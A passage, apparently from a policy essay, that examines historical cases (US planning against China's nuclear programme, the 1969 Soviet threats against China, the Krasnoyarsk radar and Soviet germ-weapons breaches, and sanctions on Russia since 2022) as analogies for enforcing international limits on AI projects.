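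The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, reported in April on how to make China accept a test ban. Their options included sabotage, a naval blockade, air attacks on nuclear sites and the use of a single tactical nuclear weapon. They called open military force unrealistic, partly because China might not keep its word if it signed under pressure. They thought Soviet support could determine whether a war escalated or China quickly surrendered. Burr and Richelson, who collected the documents in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001), comment that the Chiefs overrated Moscow's influence because they did not grasp how far the Soviet Union and China had already fallen out.

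Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May. Dobrynin refused to discuss it and complained about a planned NATO missile force that would give West Germany a role in nuclear decisions. Kennedy considered giving up that force in return for Soviet help, but his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

In July the diplomat Averell Harriman went to Moscow to finish the test ban. Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. He said nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, since countries without them shouted the loudest. A Chinese delegation had also just broken off ideological talks with the Soviet leadership, and Burr and Richelson think it would have been too politically risky for him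 to discuss an attack on a fellow communist state with Americans.

The Soviet Union had already tried a milder measure in 1960, when it withdrew its nuclear advisers from China. Shen and Xia, in *Between Aid and Restriction*, judge that the withdrawal set the programme back significantly but came far too late to stop it.

### The methods of attack

Some of the early ideas were casual. William Foster, who directed the American arms control agency, recalled Kennedy thinking aloud about sending an unmarked aircraft to destroy the Chinese facilities. *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (National Security Archive, 2014) draws on the diary of Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, who recorded talk of such an "accident" at a White House meeting in June 1963.

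American planning became more serious after Khrushchev's refusal. At the end of July the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack the nuclear sites with conventional weapons. The plan they completed in December needed so many flights that they suggested also studying a nuclear attack. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the security chief of the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, came to Washington and proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961. The CIA and Taiwan nevertheless agreed to study raids together.

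Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, led the first detailed civilian study of an attack and examined four methods. He finished the study in April 1964, five months after Kennedy's assassination.

| Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Open American air attack without nuclear weapons | Complete destruction would take too many flights |
| Air attack by Taiwan | Taiwan could not do it alone, and the United States could not hide its help |
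| Ground attack by agents inside China | The United States had no such agents |
| A 100-man sabotage team dropped by air from Taiwan | It could badly damage a plant but not destroy it completely |

Robert Johnson saw real benefits in destroying the programme, mainly that India and Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs. But he thought the United States might not know where all the sites were. Even a successful attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia, and much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack. He preferred to keep sabotage in reserve in case China attacked a neighbour.

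Robert Johnson was right to doubt the intelligence, but it misled him too. American analysts assumed that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium, and mistakenly believed that Baotou had a plutonium reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Johnson described that plant as incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete, but it had produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant running. Attackers of an AI project could similarly bomb the largest data centre while the important work continued elsewhere.

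He also thought international opinion might accept an attack if most countries had agreed to stop producing material for bombs and China openly flouted the agreement. However, he expected China to test a bomb before anyone could negotiate such a treaty. Supporters of AI limits face the same timing problem, because a treaty makes an attack more legitimate only if it is in force before the forbidden system exists.

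### The decision not to attack

In an earlier study, from October 1963, Robert Johnson had argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. American weapons could reach China, while Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. He thought China's leaders were cautious and wanted the bomb mainly to deter an attack on their own territory. In terms of the inequality used earlier for data centres, he thought both the danger from the project and the chance of ending it by force were low.

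McGeorge Bundy, who stayed on under President Lyndon Johnson, thought the State Department was playing down the political effects. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that he wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. Burr and Richelson find it unclear whether he was endorsing the strike or further study of it. After the Chinese test, George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that the United States would suffer far more than China if each lost its two or three largest cities. By his reasoning, even a small Chinese arsenal could matter a great deal.

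On 15 September 1964 Bundy, Rusk, the Secretary of Defense and the head of the CIA agreed that it would be better to let China test than to attack alone and unprovoked. They left open an attack on the nuclear sites if fighting with China broke out for some other reason, and wanted to ask Moscow again about a joint warning or joint military action. The president approved this the same day. Ten days later Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower. China exploded its bomb on 16 October.

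The president had already rejected an unprovoked American attack before Dobrynin answered, so the Soviet refusal removed only the option of acting together, though Burr and Richelson think it effectively settled the argument. Fear of a wider war probably mattered more. The president was trying to keep China out of the conflict in Vietnam, and he was campaigning for re-election as the candidate of peace. A 1950 treaty also obliged the Soviet Union to help China if it was attacked by Japan or a state allied with Japan, as the United States was. Relations between Moscow and Beijing had become bad, but nobody could be sure that Moscow would ignore the treaty.

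The calmer view of the danger made these risks look unnecessary. A summary of Robert Johnson's work reached President Lyndon Johnson in May 1964, though nobody knows how much it influenced him. Kennedy, who had been more alarmed, probably never saw the 1963 study, and Burr and Richelson do not claim to know what he would have done. McGeorge Bundy wrote in 1988 that the talk of attacking China had never involved serious planning. The documents show that officials did plan for an attack, but they do not show that either president came close to ordering one.

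The forecast of Chinese caution proved more accurate than Kennedy's fears, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. That is a strong argument against acting on an untested fear of a rival's weapon, but a weaker one against acting on the fear of losing control of a superintelligence. A cautious government can own a bomb for decades without using it, but its caution might not be enough to control a system more capable than its owners.

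### The Soviet threats of 1969

By 1969 China had a few nuclear weapons and was openly hostile to the Soviet Union. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed 31 of them. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, Gerson (2010) argues that Mao Zedong meant the ambush to deter Soviet aggression, but that Moscow took it as aggression by an unpredictable enemy. On 15 March the two sides fought there again with much larger forces, and the Soviet Union probably started this second battle.

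Moscow then combined offers of talks with hints of nuclear attack. Soviet radio told Chinese listeners, in Mandarin, that Soviet rockets had unlimited range, but Soviet officials denied that this was a threat. Premier Zhou Enlai dismissed it as "an empty show of strength". In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia, where they practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites. On 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, the region in the far west of China where some of those sites were.

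Five days later Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman of the State Department. He asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations, much the same question American officials had asked Moscow six years earlier. Stearman said he could not predict this exactly, but that Washington would be very concerned and would want to stay out of the conflict.

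American officials disagreed about what the approach meant. In a memo collected in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001), Secretary of State William Rogers put the chance of a Soviet attack at less than fifty-fifty. His specialists doubted that a strike could permanently remove the Chinese threat. But Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in a margin that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly".

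The Nixon administration decided to stay neutral. One of Kissinger's staff thought a limited war might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons, but academic advisers warned that a Soviet attack would inflame Chinese nationalism and strengthen Mao. Kissinger also saw a chance to improve relations with China. A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that he had threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear retaliation against more than 130 targets, but Gerson finds no support for this in the available archives.

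In both 1963 and 1969, one superpower sought the other's help or acceptance and did not get it. Khrushchev did not want to be seen plotting against another communist state, and Nixon and Kissinger hoped to win China over. A coalition against an American or Chinese AI project would need other powers, and they might also prefer good relations with the violator.

### War preparations in Beijing

On 27 August, CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. He did not mention that it had also asked Washington. Gerson argues that the news made the Soviet threat believable in Beijing, because a government would hardly consult others about an attack it did not intend to make. China immediately set up a group to prepare the evacuation of its cities, and the next day it ordered general mobilisation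 along the border.

On 11 September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou at Beijing airport. Zhou told him that China had small nuclear forces and did not want war, but would consider itself at war and fight to the end if the Soviet Union bombed Chinese nuclear bases. Kosygin said that his government did not want war either, but the Chinese leaders later noticed that he had not specifically ruled out a nuclear strike. They began to suspect that the visit was meant to hide preparations for an attack.

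Chinese leaders grew more afraid even after they had agreed to formal talks with the Soviet Union. Mao and other leaders left Beijing in mid-October in case a single bomb killed them all. On 18 October Defence Minister Lin Biao, without Mao's prior approval, put China's nuclear forces on full alert, the only time China has done so. His order included a type of missile that was not yet in service. He stayed awake until the Soviet delegation's aircraft had landed. The talks opened on 20 October.

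The Soviet threat alarmed China so much that it led to the alert, which was dangerous because, as Gerson points out, Soviet forces might have mistaken it for preparation to launch and attacked first. Schelling thought compellence requires assuring the target that it will be spared if it complies. The Soviet Union had not given China that assurance, so even the arrival of Soviet negotiators looked to China like a trick.

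### Whether China's small arsenal deterred Moscow

The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers. A capable opponent could have destroyed them in a first strike. Some analysts hold that even an arsenal this small deters an attack, because the attacker can never be certain of destroying every weapon.

A simple calculation gives this some support. Suppose China had ten usable weapons, and a Soviet strike had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one independently of the others. The chance that at least one survived would be about 65 per cent. Raising the chance of destroying each weapon to 99 per cent would still leave about a 10 per cent chance that at least one survived. A surviving weapon might not have reached a Soviet city, but American intelligence listed possible nuclear retaliation among the reasons Moscow might hold back.

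Gerson doubts that the arsenal was the main deterrent. Drawing partly on Lyle Goldstein's article *Do Nascent WMD Arsenals Deter?* (2003), he reports that most Soviet military specialists did not fear a Chinese nuclear reprisal. The Chinese also had little faith in their nuclear weapons. Mao had said in November 1968 that China was in a sense still a non-nuclear power and would have to fight with conventional weapons. China threatened instead to answer a nuclear strike with a long ground war, fought by its enormous army and population. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, was terrified of a Chinese invasion.

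There may also have been no planned attack to deter. Gerson finds no available evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike, and thinks the threats were mainly meant to bring China to negotiate, although he allows that Moscow may have given more thought to a conventional strike. According to a Hoover Institution article, however, Moscow did seriously consider a nuclear strike. Shevchenko says that Defence Minister Andrei Grechko wanted to use very large nuclear weapons against China, while the senior officer Nikolai Ogarkov warned that even a limited strike would lead to an endless war. The question is still open because the central Soviet and Chinese archives remain difficult to use.

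The best-supported explanation for Soviet restraint is the fear of a long land war, but that fear depended on a shared border. China could not invade the United States in retaliation for an attack on a data centre, and the United States would be very unlikely to try to occupy China. Each would have to rely more on its nuclear weapons, and both now have a second-strike capability.

### Whether the threat brought China to negotiate

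Gerson calls 1969 a rare success for nuclear compellence. China had ignored or put off Soviet offers of border talks in the spring, but accepted a high-level meeting two weeks after Helms spoke to reporters. The CIA came to the same conclusion at the time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) reports that news of the Soviet approaches to other governments convinced China's leaders that the threats were real.

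Other evidence suggests that China might have negotiated anyway. On 22 March, long before he took the nuclear threats seriously, Mao told Zhou to prepare for talks. China may have delayed in April because a foreign enemy was useful for a Communist Party congress. On 24 May it offered to negotiate if Moscow first admitted that the old border treaties were unequal, a condition China knew Moscow would reject. The Hoover Institution's account gives more weight to the death of the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh in early September, which provided an occasion for contact. The defeat in Xinjiang also alarmed Mao, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the nuclear hints.

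The threat probably brought the talks forward, since China began urgent preparations for war immediately after Helms's remarks. But Moscow had asked only for negotiations, a small concession for China, and the two countries took decades to settle the border. China kept its nuclear weapons and tested two more on 23 and 29 September, less than three weeks after the airport meeting, while its leaders still expected an attack.

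## Soviet breaches of the missile-defence and biological weapons treaties

The Soviet Union secretly broke two arms control treaties that it had helped to write. It built a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did not allow one. It also ran a large germ weapons programme, which the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned. It eventually tore the radar down, but the germ weapons programme outlived the Soviet Union, and according to the United States, Russia still has one. Washington relied on exposure and, in the case of the radar, on withholding other agreements that Moscow wanted. It did not threaten force over either breach.

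### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty tightly limited defences against long-range missiles, so that each superpower would stay exposed to the other's retaliation. Such defences need large radars to guide their interceptors. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, Nitze and Timbie explained that the negotiators had restricted radars because they took longer to build than any other part of a missile defence. A state preparing to break out of the treaty would have to start with the radars, which would give its rival years of warning.

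Article VI(b) of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood far inland and faced north-east across Siberia. The United States discovered it by satellite in 1983, and Soviet officials said it tracked objects in space.

The real reason for putting the radar at Krasnoyarsk was cost. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), the arms control scholar Michael Krepon draws on a book by two former Soviet experts. The Soviet Union had a gap in its warning coverage to the north-east, but builders at a legal site such as Norilsk would have faced brutal weather and no infrastructure, so Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk. A secret CIA report of June 1986 reached much the same conclusion, according to Hoffman's *The Glasnost tours* (2010). The Christian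 Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* argued that Moscow should have asked Washington for an exception.

American hardliners saw the radar as evidence that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war. They were probably wrong about that, but the breach was hard to dispute. Prominent American supporters of arms control, including McGeorge Bundy and Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the treaty, also rejected the Soviet explanation.

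### From denial to dismantling

Mikhail Gorbachev inherited the half-built radar when he came to power in 1985. By the end of 1986 his officials knew that it was illegal. Katayev (1986), an internal note by a Communist Party defence specialist, states that the radar contradicted Article VI(b). Soviet officials continued to deny the violation in public, but in September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to take members of the US Congress to the site, where the group took more than 1,000 photographs. On 23 October Gorbachev offered Shultz a one-year halt to construction, and Shultz replied that only dismantling the radar would be enough.

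A month later six senior Soviet officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, considered what they could get in exchange for the radar. Their memo, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), suggested a longer halt if the United States took similar steps at its radars in Greenland and Britain, which Moscow considered illegal. As a last resort, it proposed dismantling the equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. The Soviets had reason to want that promise because President Reagan was pursuing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a much larger missile defence than the treaty allowed.

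In July 1988, Moscow publicly offered to dismantle the radar if the United States agreed to keep observing the missile-defence treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that a Soviet official still insisted the radar was for tracking space objects. The Christian Science Monitor objected that the Soviet Union was setting a condition for ending its own violation of the treaty.

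The United States refused to make concessions in return for compliance. It had signed the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in December 1987 while the radar was still standing, but when a review of the ABM Treaty broke up in August 1988, Washington declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that Washington might also call the radar a "material breach", which would give it legal grounds for abandoning the treaty. The threat was credible because Reagan's missile-defence plans already gave him a reason to leave.

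Nitze and Timbie drafted a demand that the Soviet Union destroy two antennas and the two buildings that held them. It could keep the power supply and other structures, provided that these did not make the radar quicker to rebuild. In return, they suggested a joint statement expressing satisfaction with the ABM Treaty, without any commitment to stay in it.

In the autumn Gorbachev proposed turning the radar station into an international space research centre. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the quarrel was by then largely about saving face, because the Americans wanted the Soviets to confess and the Soviets were determined not to.

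Gorbachev gave way in September 1989, writing to President George H. W. Bush that he would dismantle the station without conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation of the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported him as saying that the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo. Demolition began in May 1990, and the two countries signed START, which cut strategic weapons, in July 1991.

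### The secret germ-weapons programme

Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their germ-weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the convention that banned it. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, summarised for the US Congress the findings of the standard history of the programme, a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. The programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Seven or eight reserve plants could together have started making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

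The Biological Weapons Convention did not allow inspectors to check for Soviet breaches. Britain's draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both.

The United States may have given Moscow a reason to suspect it of cheating. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but for more than a year afterwards a double agent falsely told Soviet intelligence that it was continuing in secret. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that this story did not influence the Soviet Union's decision to expand its own programme.

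In the spring of 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed 68 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the laboratory but could not prove it, and some American scientists doubted them. As late as 1988, the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* called the evidence "largely discredited". It said the same of American charges of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia, which independent scientists never confirmed. Those charges probably made the true charge about Sverdlovsk easier to dismiss. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported that Russian and American researchers later traced the spores to the military site, using Russian health records and two years of interviews with survivors.

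Much better evidence arrived in late October 1989, within days of Shevardnadze's speech about the radar, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The Kremlin papers in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show how Moscow responded. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

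The American and British ambassadors protested jointly and privately on 14 May 1990. Three days later Secretary of State James Baker handed Shevardnadze a paper on the programme as they drove to see a monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also had a military centre for weaponising viruses. Shevardnadze's prepared reply to Baker on 1 August was "We have no biological weapons." Nine months earlier he had told parliament that Soviet foreign policy was to admit mistakes and correct them.

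According to Leitenberg, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government without success on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. It let British and American experts visit some sites in January 1991, but the experts left more suspicious than before.

### Yeltsin's admission and the failed inspections

Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In 1992, as president of Russia and under American pressure, he admitted that there had been an offensive programme and promised to abolish it. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that he also acknowledged the leak from the military compound. But he kept the officers who had run the programme, and they advised him to continue it.

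After further defections, the United States and Britain concluded that the work was still going on. In September 1992 they got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, which promised access to the Defence Ministry's biological sites. Russian negotiators then obstructed the talks on carrying this out, and the talks ended in 1996. President Clinton appealed to Yeltsin repeatedly, but Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin had long since stopped taking responsibility for the matter.

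Western governments had more success where they offered money. They paid to convert the laboratories of Biopreparat and the Ministry of Agriculture through American and European programmes. In return they gained access to those laboratories and some assurance that the work there had become civilian, but the three main Defence Ministry laboratories stayed closed to them.

The State Department's annual compliance report (2025), the latest published American finding to cover Russia's conduct in detail, states that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program". The department believes Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. Its public evidence is mostly indirect: incomplete declarations, closed sites, and costly renovation at the former virus centre in Zagorsk, now Sergiyev Posad. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that outsiders could not know whether the closed laboratories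 still did offensive work. The published evidence does not settle the question, though the department may have secret intelligence that does.

The department also reported that the two governments did not discuss the issue in 2024. In May of that year it imposed sanctions on targets including three Russian government bodies and four companies connected with chemical and biological weapons. In October 2026 the two governments were in dispute over the death of a worker from a plague research centre in Siberia. According to Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026), Washington told Moscow that its failure to disclose details was contrary to its international health obligations. The complaint concerns disease reporting and does not establish a weapons violation.

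### Complaints to the Security Council

Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, a party that suspects a breach may complain to the UN Security Council, and all parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Russia or any other permanent member can veto an investigation of itself. The United States and Britain never lodged such a complaint about the Soviet programme.

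Russia is the only state that has used the biological weapons treaty's procedure for complaining to the UN Security Council. In 2022 it accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine and asked the Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Any of the three opponents could have vetoed the proposal even if it had won enough votes.

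Both governments say they want the Biological Weapons Convention strengthened. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) called for a mechanism to investigate alleged breaches. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) told the US Senate that Washington was trying to strengthen enforcement and to create an AI system for verifying the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that a working group of the parties, set up in 2022, was still examining such measures in August 2026. Better investigations would help establish the facts, but the Security Council would still decide on any UN sanctions.

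### Why the two breaches ended differently

The radar was 30 storeys high, and satellites could show its location and the direction it faced, which were what broke the rule. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same laboratory may be legal or illegal depending on what its owners intend. A cap on large AI training runs is closer to the radar rule, and a ban on research into more efficient training is closer to the germ ban. But visibility alone did not secure compliance, since Moscow kept the radar for more than six years after satellites found it.

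Moscow also had less to lose by giving up the radar than the germ programme. The station would have improved Soviet warning of an attack, but it was unfinished, and Krepon notes that an enemy could quickly destroy such large installations in wartime. The germ programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. Its weapons could have reached Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the continental United States. It also had powerful protectors in the General Staff, the arms industry and the Academy of Sciences. A government that expected superintelligence to decide its future would probably value its AI project more than Moscow valued either the radar or the germ programme.

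Gorbachev wanted the strategic arms treaty that Washington was withholding. He also wanted to weaken the case for American missile defences, which Reagan had justified partly by pointing to Krasnoyarsk. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* presented Shevardnadze's confession as an attempt to remove that argument.

The Soviet Union wanted just as much from the West in 1990 and 1991, but the United States did not withhold arms agreements over germ weapons. Leitenberg counts up to fifteen fruitless approaches over a period that ended in the month Bush signed START. Bush had reasons for restraint. Germany was reuniting, Gorbachev was losing power, and a public quarrel might have helped the hardliners. Refusing to sign would also have meant losing the cuts in Soviet missiles. The germ programme survived, but that does not show that withholding START would have failed, because Washington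 never tried it.

A change of leadership helped in the radar case. Ustinov, who had chosen the site, died in 1984, so Gorbachev could admit the mistake without blaming himself. He had less control over the germ programme. Military officials habitually lied to him about it, although Politburo papers prove that he knew it existed. CISSM, the University of Maryland centre where Leitenberg worked, says in its description of the 2012 book that others thwarted Gorbachev's attempts to end the programme. Even the complete change of regime that brought Yeltsin to power produced a confession but did not open the military laboratories. An AI project run by the armed forces could likewise continue after a president promised to stop it.

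### American pressure and Gorbachev's policy

Asia Times credits the dismantling of the radar to Reagan and Bush, who kept demanding it and refused every compromise. The Soviet offers support this. Over two years, Moscow offered to pause construction, then to make a trade, then to turn the radar into a space centre, and finally to dismantle it unconditionally, while the American demand stayed the same. If Washington had accepted the space centre, the antennas might well have remained standing.

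But American accusations had produced only denials before Gorbachev came to power. He wanted to cut nuclear arms for his own reasons, he let members of Congress inspect the radar site, and he halted construction ten months before Washington's threat of August 1988. A Soviet leader who cared less about a strategic arms treaty could have finished the radar and gone without the treaty. Gorbachev's policy probably explains why Moscow was willing to bargain at all, and American pressure probably explains why it dismantled the radar for almost nothing in return.

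Not all of his successors accepted his concessions. Krepon suspects, though he calls this speculative, that resentment among Russian generals later contributed to the missile deployment that ended the INF Treaty. The United States also gave up the rule it had enforced when it withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, twelve years after the demolition began.

The American method depended on having time as well as a willing opponent. The United States could refuse compromises for six years because the radar was unfinished and Soviet missile defences were not about to become effective. The hypothetical Chinese training run described earlier would take twelve days, which is too short for this method.

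## Sanctions and force against Russia since 2022

In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, openly breaking the UN Charter's ban on using force against other states. It announced its "special military operation" while the Security Council was holding an emergency meeting on Ukraine. The United States had responded to the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Soviet germ weapons mainly by complaining and withholding agreements. This time it and its allies froze Russia's reserves, cut off much of its trade and armed Ukraine, but they would not fight Russia themselves. The war continues as of December 2026.

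### The votes at the United Nations

On 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion began, eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for a draft resolution demanding that Russia withdraw. China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The draft's supporters had already weakened it to win votes. PBS reported that they had dropped a reference to Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers enforcement.

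According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis*, Norway objected that Russia was a party to the dispute and should have abstained. The Council still counted Russia's vote. The Charter does not require parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on enforcement, but removing Chapter VII, which covers enforcement, from the draft arguably strengthened Norway's objection.

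No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly cannot order sanctions or force. On 2 March 2022 it voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw immediately and unconditionally, according to UN News' *General Assembly resolution demands end to Russian offensive in Ukraine* (2022). A February 2026 resolution demanded only a ceasefire but received less support, passing by 107 to 12, with 51 abstentions. The United States abstained, and its delegate said that some of the wording could distract from the peace talks, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Marks ‘Grim’ Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine* (2026).

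### Reserves, banks, technology and oil

With the Council blocked, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others imposed sanctions on their own authority. China and India did not join, and both bought more Russian oil.

The coalition's quickest measure was to freeze the Russian central bank's reserves, which it agreed to do within days. *EU sanctions against Russia*, a page by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts the frozen assets at about €260 billion, close to half of what Russia held. The money still belongs to Russia, so it could serve as the kind of hostage that Schelling thought useful for securing lasting compliance. But until December 2025 the EU had to renew its freeze unanimously every six months, so a single member could have ended it. The EU then banned transfers back to Russia under a separate rule that does not need this renewal.

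The EU also excluded Russian banks from SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. It began with seven banks and spared two large ones that handled energy payments, because several members still depended on Russian gas. By July 2026 the EU had banned all transactions with more than 100 Russian banks, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026).

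The technology controls ban exports of goods such as advanced chips, electronic components and quantum computers. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that the EU added restrictions on AI services in October 2025. Russia has continued to get banned goods through other countries. In July 2026 the EU tightened export rules for 27 more entities outside Russia that it accused of supplying the Russian arms industry or helping to evade sanctions. Fourteen were in China, including Hong Kong, and the others in Türkiye, Kyrgyzstan, India, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

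Oil was harder to sanction because the coalition feared that prices would soar if Russian oil left the world market. The EU stopped buying most of it, but the coalition let its own firms ship and insure Russian oil for other buyers if it sold at or below a capped price. The cap for crude was $60 a barrel in December 2022, and the EU's cap is now $44.10, according to White & Case's *EU adopts 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026).

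Russia evaded the cap with a shadow fleet, mostly old tankers with obscure owners and no Western insurance. The EU had sanctioned 673 of these ships by July 2026. KSE Institute's *Russia Chartbook* (2026), published in Kyiv, estimates that the shadow fleet carried 67 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil exports in October. Russia's oil exports sold for an average of $102.7 a barrel that month, more than twice the cap.

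The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 raised oil prices and weakened the sanctions further. In March the United States began issuing 30-day waivers for Russian oil already at sea, and in May it issued a third. Energy Connects' *US Issues New Russia Oil Waiver as Iran War Crunches Supplies* (2026) reported that Asian importers had lobbied for longer relief. The coalition's largest member eased the pressure just when Russia's main export was most valuable. Enforcers of AI limits would also be tempted to ease sanctions if the violator supplied something they needed, such as American chip designs or Chinese rare earths.

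### What the sanctions cost Russia

The Russian economy did much better than forecasters expected. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund predicted that it would shrink by 8.5 per cent that year, but it shrank by less than 2 per cent. Heavy military spending then helped push growth above 4 per cent in both 2023 and 2024. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports growth of 1 per cent in 2025 and expects about the same in 2026 and half as much in 2027.

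President Putin said in December 2026 that Russia's economy had grown by 0.8 per cent in the first nine months of the year and would have grown by more than 11 per cent over four years, and he put unemployment at 2.2 per cent (Xinhua, *Russia's GDP grows 0.8 pct in first 9 months of 2026*, 2026). The four-year total seems to start with 2023, which leaves out the 2022 contraction. Low unemployment is also a sign of strain, because factories and the army have been competing for the same workers.

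Other figures look worse for Moscow. The KSE Institute reports a budget deficit of 5.2 trillion roubles for January to October 2026, inflation of 6.9 per cent and a central bank interest rate of 14 per cent. The European Commission calculates that EU exports to Russia in 2025 were 66 per cent below their 2021 level, and EU imports from Russia were 83 per cent below. But Russia's trade with China grew from about $147 billion in 2021 to $245 billion in 2024, replacing much of the trade Russia had lost.

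Nobody can precisely separate the cost of sanctions from the cost of the war. Before the invasion, the IMF expected Russia's economy to grow by 2.8 per cent in 2022, but output ended the year about 4 per cent below that forecast. The war itself caused some of that gap, and high oil prices narrowed it.

The oil discount gives a narrower estimate. In October 2026 buyers paid $22.3 a barrel less for Russian oil than the market price, compared with usually a few dollars less before the war. If the discount applied to all 6.8 million barrels a day Russia exported, it cost the country about $4.7 billion that month, or 18 per cent of what the oil would have earned at the market price. Russia still earned $21.1 billion from oil exports that month, compared with a monthly average of about $15 billion in 2021.

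The Council of the EU's *EU sanctions against Russia* claims that Russia's oil and gas revenues have fallen by almost 80 per cent since before the war. That is hard to reconcile with these earnings. The figure may refer to what EU countries pay Russia for energy, which the Commission puts at 85 per cent below its 2021 level.

Ukrainian attacks have also recently damaged Russia's economy. Charter'97's *Russia's Economy Is Beginning To Stall Due To Ukrainian Attacks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that oil refining has fallen by 18 per cent and that lower shipments, partly a result of attacks on ports, took 0.7 percentage points off GDP growth. In August and September Russia exported less oil than at any time since the invasion began.

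### Three aims with different results

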